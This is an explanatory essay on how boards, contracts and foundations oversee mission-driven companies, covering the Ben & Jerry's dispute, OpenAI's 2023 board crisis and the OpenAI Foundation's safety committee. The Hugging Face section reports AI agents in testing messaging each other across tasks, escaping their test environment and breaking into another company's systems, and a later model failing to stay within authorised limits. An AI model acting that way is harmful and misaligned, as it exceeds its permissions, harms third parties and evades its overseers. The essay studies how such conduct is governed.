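### The wording of the contract and the August 2026 ruling

The merger agreement neither sets a maximum length of service nor expressly forbids one. Magnum can therefore argue that a director whose one-year term has expired has not been removed, and that the agreement leaves the parent company any powers it does not give to the board.

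The directors have the better argument on this point. The agreement obliges the parent to elect the candidates whom the independent directors name, and that duty means little if the parent can decide who may be a candidate. The agreement also defines an "Ineligible Director", a term that covers only people who had opposed the original sale, for example by refusing to tender their shares. The drafters considered whom to bar from the board and did not mention long service. Magnum has a stronger case when it asks directors to follow its code of conduct, since the agreement requires them to follow Unilever's, although the code must leave them free to do their job.

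No court has settled these questions. On 21 August 2026, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the claims. He held that the "plain meaning" of the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the charity a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Disputes over payments and board governance can go ahead, and Magnum is now the main defendant (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026).

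The ruling closely follows the contract's terms on who can enforce it. The agreement names individual directors among those who can enforce the rules on removal, so that part of the case goes on. It names nobody outside the two companies who can enforce the board's authority over the social mission. Castel therefore found that these plaintiffs could not bring that complaint, without finding that Unilever had respected the board's authority. It is hard to see who else would bring it, since a company whose board now consists of people close to its parent is unlikely to sue that parent.

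The charity's funding was vulnerable for a similar reason. The agreement guaranteed contributions of $1.1 million a year, adjusted for prices and sales, for at least ten years. After that, they continue unless the charity's work ceases to be "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the charity's trustees joined the lawsuit in March 2026 after Magnum stopped paying. They now have to argue with Magnum, which holds the money, over what is reasonable.

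### Votes, contracts and term rules as sources of power

The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a chair and six other directors in 24 days and voluntarily gave its reasons. The Ben & Jerry's directors have been in court over their second lawsuit for almost two years. They have to prove a breach, show that they have standing to sue, and persuade a judge to order a remedy, while the business carries on without them. A guardian with votes can act without going to court, and the losing side has to bring any legal challenge. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business, which puts it closer to the Novo Nordisk Foundation than to the Ben & Jerry's board.

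A contract also depends more on who owns the company. Unilever negotiated the agreement to win a takeover and had a reason to honour it while customers and staff remembered the promise. Magnum inherited the agreement 25 years later. The Danish foundation cannot sell its A shares, so control cannot pass to a new owner with different plans, although the foundation's own board can change its mind.

Still, the contract was worth having. Unilever was buying the company outright and did not have to give outsiders any say, yet the directors influenced the business for two decades, and the founders gave up almost nothing for this. Few investors would give up a majority of the votes to get the same promise. A founder who can get only a contract should make each clause enforceable by a named person who does not work for the owner, and should have money for a lawsuit set aside in advance.

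Both cases also show that the length of a term matters less than who controls renewal. Members of the imaginary dam board were easy to pressure because a minister reappointed them every year. Ben & Jerry's directors also faced re-election every year, but their own colleagues chose the candidates, so short terms did them no harm for 25 years. They became vulnerable when the parent company claimed the right to decide who was eligible.

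The directors' long service had made that claim easier to defend. To most investors, a chair in her eighteenth year looks like a governance problem, even if the contract allows it. If the 2000 agreement had set a nine-year limit and staggered the directors' start dates, they would have left one or two at a time, and their colleagues would have chosen each replacement. Magnum imposed its limit all at once, on directors who had joined under other rules, during a lawsuit against the company.

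Another fault in the agreement hurt the owner. Only the independent directors could ask for the removal of one of their own. If the allegations against Mittal are true, Magnum had no proper way to act on them unless her colleagues agreed, and they were her allies in the lawsuit. An arbitrator whom both sides had accepted in advance, with power to remove a director for proven misconduct, could have heard the evidence without putting the other directors' seats at risk.

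## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and reverses itself, November 2023

OpenAI's board in 2023 had full legal control of the business it oversaw, unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, who had a contract but no votes. It still lost a dispute with its chief executive in five days.

### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The directors later concluded that donations would not pay for the mission, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership that could take investors' money. It kept this structure until October 2025.

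According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), OpenAI's charity controlled the business through a small company it owned, which had the power to run the business as the partnership's general partner. The same company managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft had a minority stake. Investors and employees accepted a cap on their returns, with anything above it going to the charity, and signed terms that put the mission ahead of profit. One agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

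The directors owed their duties to the charity and its mission, not to investors. They also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered to Microsoft because its licences would not cover AGI.

The board had six seats, according to *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023). Three belonged to co-founders who worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority of directors could add or remove members, according to *Non-profit motives*, so directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat.

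Fan and Nguyen question how independent the three outside directors were, and suggest that the directors' other interests may have influenced the board's decisions. D'Angelo's company was developing a chat platform that Fan and Nguyen regard as a competitor to OpenAI, though he disputes this. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to the long-term future. But the three could not have dismissed Altman without the support of one of the founders, because a majority required four votes.

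### From the dismissal to Altman's return

That founder was Sutskever, who had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and setting executives against each other, Fortune (2026) reports. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had doubts too. She, Toner and Sutskever began to document Altman's conduct, and the board voted to dismiss him on 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

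On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal, saying without examples that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman, who had not been at the meeting, as chair. They expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including that of the director of research.

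Over the weekend, investors and employees pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors were reluctant to explain themselves even inside the company. At one meeting, Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors gave their reasons or resigned within 30 minutes. By Sunday night, talks on Altman's return had failed, and the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

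On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at the company. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier. He testified in 2026 that he had been trying to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

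The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares, and Aprill and colleagues thought the letter would have meant more if its signers had not stood to gain from the sale. The company's collapse would probably have ended the sale. The sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion, almost three times OpenAI's valuation less than ten months earlier.

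By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the next board. GeekWire describes a text thread in which Altman discussed candidates with three Microsoft executives, including chief executive Satya Nadella. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president called Summers "too risky". Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether the executives could accept this too.

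OpenAI announced an agreement in principle late that evening, and by 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had removed him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and only D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

### The outside review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report.

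WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review had concluded the old board acted in good faith, according to OODAloop (2024).

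The new directors had an interest in the result of WilmerHale's review, since they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. But the summary does not fully vindicate Altman, because WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement, including the line about candour, had accurately described its reasons.

After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also added three directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the text thread. The company strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

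### Testimony from the former directors

Toner wrote a few days after Altman's return that the decision to dismiss him had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She and McCauley gave more detail in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which failed because he had sued too late.

Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another the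 opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

*Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". The former directors have an interest in justifying their decision to dismiss him, and no court has ruled on whose account is right. Still, Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter to bring Altman back, so their criticism carries more weight than it would if they had always opposed him.

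This testimony fits WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not prompt the dismissal. But trust and safety are hard to separate for a board that relies on managers for its information. If directors cannot believe the chief executive, they cannot tell whether any release is safe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, similarly said that no non-profit board can accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information.

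### Whether staff and capital made legal control worthless

Many observers concluded that the board's power had been an illusion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) draws the milder lesson that mechanisms for overseeing AI companies "may not be as powerful as they appear". Altman said in 2024 that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

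OpenAI's most valuable asset was its staff. Almost all of them were ready to leave together, and Microsoft could employ them at once. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft almost immediately made a backup plan to take in OpenAI's executives and much of its talent. OpenAI also trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres, and Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft could withhold that computing power. Fan and Nguyen cite a report that OpenAI had by then received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment.

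The directors' duty to the mission made the employees' threat to leave harder to resist. If the employees had left, the charity would have controlled a company with very few staff, and the researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose board has no duty to put humanity ahead of shareholders. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that giving in was less harmful.

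Other facts point to how this board used its power. It gave one vague sentence of explanation for dismissing a popular chief executive and did not elaborate for five days. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason, and called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. They had no permanent successor ready, and their first choice soon threatened to resign. In their letter, employees attacked the directors' competence as well as their decision.

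The directors had a case for secrecy before the vote, because they had exactly four votes out of six and the plan would have failed if Altman had learned of it and won over one of them. That risk does not explain their silence afterwards. Sutskever had already written a memo, and the directors could have prepared a version for senior staff and Microsoft before they voted. They could also have let Altman respond in the days that followed, perhaps by suspending him during an inquiry.

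Nobody can know whether a better explanation would have held the company together, because the board never offered one. Murati's ultimatum gave the directors the option of explaining themselves, which suggests that good reasons might still have persuaded people. But she signed the letter even though she had helped document the complaints and already knew many of the reasons. So did Sutskever, who knew as much as anyone. Once a mass departure looked likely, even people who shared the board's concerns put the company's survival first.

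Legal control still gave the board some power. No investor could overrule the dismissal or replace the directors, so Altman had to negotiate his return with the board, and he did not get everything his supporters wanted. The employees had demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo stayed. They had proposed Taylor and Will Hurd, a former OpenAI director, but only Taylor got a seat. Altman was off the board for more than three months and accepted an outside investigation of events that included his own conduct.

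The board lost a majority willing to question Altman on safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who left. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a safety background, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation also replaced a company's leaders quickly, but it had given its reasons, and a drug company keeps its factories and patents when people resign. Resignations can more easily break up an AI developer that rents its computing power and pays staff partly in shares. Its board needs evidence it can show to staff and a successor who has already seen that evidence. It also needs a computing contract, negotiated years before any dispute, that the provider cannot use as leverage when the chief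 executive changes.

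## OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee since 2025

In December 2024, thirteen months after Sam Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end its charity's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would have run the company, and the charity would have hired staff to work on causes such as health care and education. The charity would have kept some shares, but with no more power than any other minority shareholder.

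OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization. Both supervise its charity, which is a Delaware corporation with assets in California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta of California investigated alongside her. In 2025 OpenAI changed the plan so that the charity stayed in control, and in late October both attorneys general agreed not to object.

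The business then became a PBC called OpenAI Group, and the charity took the name OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier structure and the first proposal:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | On every decision | No | On safety and security only |
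| Charity's control | Management of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety decisions |
| Charity governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The coalition Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, which makes its view that the outcome was "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal somewhat more credible. It still considered the new structure worse than the old one.

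The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worried that this would tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. The existing stake creates some of the same temptation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that a tax filing valued the stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. A Foundation director who owns no shares may still hesitate to halt a product if doing so would shrink a fund meant for medical research.

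### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds these shares, and it can also remove directors. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that vote on directors.

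A two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can also remove directors, which gives other investors one way to push back. But shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three of the nine directors the PBC had in September 2026. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, assuming one vote per share. Investors could therefore punish directors who put the mission first, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

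The charity's power to choose directors comes from the Class N shares and does not shrink when the company sells more ordinary shares. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, wrote that the charity had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control because it owns only about a quarter of the stock, but that quarter is its claim on the company's value.

### Deciding on safety without counting money

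OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. On all other issues, they balance interests as the directors of any PBC do.

Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes, and fixing it would delay the release by two months and cost $3 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not consider profit for its own sake. They could consider the researchers who would have used the model in those two months, because the mission is to benefit all of humanity. A determined director could also bring back much of the financial case by arguing that a company short of money would fall behind less careful competitors and fail in its mission.

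The mission also does not specify how much danger is acceptable. Even if it includes safety, directors must still decide whether to accept, for example, a 1% chance of a serious accident. Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI's tax form for 2022 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the form for 2024, filed in late 2025, dropped the word "safely". He thought this would make it harder to hold the boards accountable for safety. However, the tax form only describes the mission. The attorneys general required the charity to keep the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and Jennings's office described that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

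OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model that can find flaws in banking software clearly qualifies, but a contract with the Pentagon or a campaign against an AI law might not, and commercial pressure could be strong in both. If the company can classify a decision as commercial, its directors can weigh profit when making it, and the Foundation's safety committee may never see it.

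### The powers of the Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board, and remains one under the memorandum. It oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the public benefit corporation gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

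The safety committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's. The chair may attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings as an observer, and receives the information its directors regularly get and any further safety material they receive. The first chair under these terms was Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who already led the committee.

These powers are stronger than those the Ben & Jerry's directors had, because the committee does not depend on a chief executive to carry out a veto that the owner might ignore. A September 2024 board resolution and the contract with the PBC define the committee's powers. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general, but neither document is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee must approve every major release or only has the right to step in.

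Someone other than the safety committee usually decides first whether an OpenAI model is safe enough to release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous models, an internal advisory group assesses the risks, and the chief executive or a designated substitute then makes the decision, as Stokel-Walker explains. If the committee can only step in afterwards, it depends on hearing about a problem in time.

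### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence of what the committee has done comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, calls it encouraging that the committee had been able to use its powers.

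This sworn testimony, from the person who knows the committee best, makes the committee hard to dismiss as a formality. But its value is limited because neither the dates of the two requests nor the reasons for them are public. The committee existed before the restructuring, so the requests may predate the memorandum. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait over a serious danger would also both count as a delay.

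The lack of pushback from managers is also hard to interpret. They may have respected the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked them for a major concession. Unilever tolerated Ben & Jerry's independent board for two decades while the board's demands were modest.

### Hugging Face and the committee

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

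By then OpenAI's staff had received several warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, they noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand its importance. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and testing resumed three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced it.

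It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the company's investigation afterwards. If the committee heard about the June warning and let the tests continue, it misjudged or neglected a sign of danger. If it heard nothing, the reporting to it failed. Delaware law holds company directors liable for two similar failures, but only if shareholders also prove bad faith.

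The attack also exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. The memorandum lists halting a release as the most drastic measure the committee can require, but these models caused the damage before release, so a review held only at that stage would have come too late. The committee also oversees development, so it could probably have demanded a safer test environment. It is less clear whether it could have ordered the company to stop testing or training altogether.

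The number of incidents makes the question of reporting more urgent. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by November 2026 but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. If it is true, the public knew of only about a third of the incidents. The SSC's own count remains unknown.

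### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed down after the attack. In August it paused some training and testing of Astra, a model it thought might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale, and it restarted its largest training run on the 28th. The Associated Press reported another pause in late September. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

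Altman and his managers could have taken all of these steps without the committee, so a pause does not show whether the committee demanded it, agreed to it or learned of it later. Not For Private Gain credits the August pause to the company, and cites only Kolter's testimony as evidence that the committee has delayed anything. If the committee blocked GPT-6.1 Astra, that would be the clearest example yet of it using its power, and OpenAI would have good reason to publicise it.

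In August the committee also lacked an up-to-date standard to apply. OpenAI had not revised the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the new company structure or the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for critical-level models before any model reached that level. But it classified Astra as critical on 1 September without adding them, two weeks after saying it would update the framework. If the committee cannot tell managers that a model fails a written standard, it has to argue each case while the company waits to release the model.

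### Overlapping boards and Paul Christiano

For most of the first year, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the other members of the SSC were directors of the company whose releases they reviewed. Ebrahim found it hard to see how the directors could oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who had studied OpenAI's structure, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

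Sharing directors also has an advantage, because directors who attend the company's meetings learn about problems directly and depend less on reports from managers. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* also stresses that the Foundation and the company have the same mission. But the overlap weakens the power to remove directors, because the people who hold that power would have to use it against their close colleagues or themselves.

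Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six out of ten in September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, adds that Altman and Adam D'Angelo, another director, held personal stakes in the chip maker Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. (*OpenAI Report Card* also lists Greg Brockman among the shareholders.)

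The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but it lets the board judge whether a particular relationship compromises a director's independence. A bank that buys OpenAI's software may want new products quickly and at a good price, even though it has no obvious interest in unsafe ones, and its chief executive has a reason to stay on friendly terms with Altman.

To reduce the overlap, the attorneys general required OpenAI to name, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. When Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, it found that OpenAI had not yet named one. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board, and he also joined the SSC. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced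 models.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join both boards, which would have failed the requirement. The OpenAI Foundation, however, says he is one of its directors and only a non-voting observer at the PBC. This satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement, which calls for at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the PBC's board.

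California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the non-profit) besides the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would rule Christiano out. The more natural reading is someone who is a director at the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, accepts that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks early.

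Christiano gives the committee more technical knowledge and a second member with no duty to the PBC's shareholders. Some of his peers doubt that he will be independent. In a reply to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, another safety researcher argued that ties to OpenAI had led people in the field, including both of them, to behave with less integrity. The balance of votes has also changed little. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the PBC's board too, so if a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano need four of those nine to vote with them to remove a PBC director.

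### Staff for the Foundation's oversight work

Part-time directors need staff to read test results and ask follow-up questions. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, alongside a plan to spend at least $1 billion in a year. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of the Foundation's staff worked on overseeing the company. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the Foundation also wanted an executive director, but for overseeing its grants.

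Taylor did little to answer this criticism when he testified at the Musk trial. When a lawyer asked whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC does the research and "ensures safety". The PBC builds the models, so it is reasonable for it to employ the researchers. But under the memorandum the Foundation is responsible for checking their work, and that duty falls to the board Taylor chairs.

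The PBC must give the Foundation reasonable services, staff and access to models free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC is short of analysts, the board has either not asked for them or not insisted.

Borrowed staff would solve only part of the problem, because an engineer who will return to the PBC next year has a reason to soften his criticism. With assets of $167 billion, the Foundation could pay for a small staff of its own. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, or 1% of what it planned to give away in that first year.

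### The attorneys general as enforcers

Jennings's office holds that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Fewer than a million voters therefore elect the official who speaks for everyone. Bonta has a similar role over charitable assets in California, and his memorandum with the Foundation gives him several ways to carry it out:

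- Senior PBC executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in its Class N rights, or moving either headquarters out of California.
- He can hire experts to review those transactions, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.
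- Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

An outsider with his own lawyers can enforce OpenAI's memorandum, unlike the Ben & Jerry's agreement. The memorandum also provides funding for expert help with proposed changes to OpenAI's structure, but not for experts to examine a dangerous model. The meetings it requires do not include the SSC.

The state also has its own economic interest in OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the company brings California thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the concessions he had won. An official who wants a company to stay may hesitate to impose conditions that would make it leave.

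This does not seem to have stopped Bonta. In September 2026 he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he issued a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported OpenAI's reply that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that Iowa's attorney general was leading a group from 15 states that was also seeking answers.

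On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Not For Private Gain agrees that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, but considers OpenAI's the most serious.

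CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the legal claims are public nuisance and unfair competition. Bonta could bring both against a company with no charity or special mission, and neither requires him to prove what the Foundation's directors knew or whether they put the mission first. A victory on these grounds would leave open whether the SSC did its job.

The fines may have little effect. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though it could count them differently. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would have far more effect. Anything the Foundation had to pay would come from money it holds for the public, whom Bonta is suing to protect.

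Musk sued too late, so the court did not rule on the charity's mission. Unless he wins his appeal, the attorneys general remain the only outsiders who have forced OpenAI to change its structure. His lawsuit still gave the public useful information because it brought Kolter and Taylor to court, where they described the committee and the Foundation under oath. The attorneys general do not publish what they learn at their regular meetings.

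OpenAI's annual report on its mission could provide some of that information without a lawsuit. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish one at least once a year, so the first was due around late October 2026. The PBC had not published one when Not For Private Gain finished its September review. The coalition asked that the report explain when the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had and what it had heard about the incidents before Hugging Face. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate "progress toward its mission", so OpenAI could write mainly about grants and new products.

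### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's rights, since new investors could buy ordinary shares while the Foundation kept its Class N shares. The Safety and Security Committee's powers depend partly on an unpublished contract, so outsiders cannot check whether a listing would affect its terms.

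The danger is that the Foundation agrees to give up some of its control over the PBC. For example, bankers might advise that the PBC's shares would sell for more if ordinary shareholders elected two of its nine directors. The PBC would need the Foundation's written approval, but nine of the 11 people deciding for the Foundation would also be directors of the PBC, which would want to raise the money. The Foundation would have to notify Bonta 21 days before giving its approval. The notice clause does not give him a veto, so to stop the change he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

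Those nine would owe their duty to the mission when voting as Foundation directors. They could honestly conclude that more capital would serve the mission, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that their real concern was the share price. Kolter and Christiano could object to the change but not block it.

A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue over how the PBC's directors balance profit against other interests. Delaware requires plaintiffs in such a suit to hold a 2% stake, which would be worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI reached in March 2026. After a listing, they would need only $2 million of stock. Most would be investors with a strong financial reason to argue that a costly delay was a commercial decision, not a safety one.

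## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes some of the company's directors, so it affects safety mainly through the people it puts on the board. Anthropic has not described the Trust as having the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's safety committee has.

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders used to work at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They set up Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, however, it said this legal form did not give directors enough reason to weigh the public's interests against profit. The company wanted someone with no financial stake in it to eventually choose a majority of the directors.

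Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market.

### The Class T share and the phased majority

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. The company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses, and turned the committee into a purpose trust under Delaware law. The Trust has five seats for voting trustees. Morley and colleagues, the outside lawyers who helped design it, explain that a Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the Trust under Delaware law. The voting trustees own no Anthropic shares and receive none of its profits,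 and Anthropic pays them only for their time and service.

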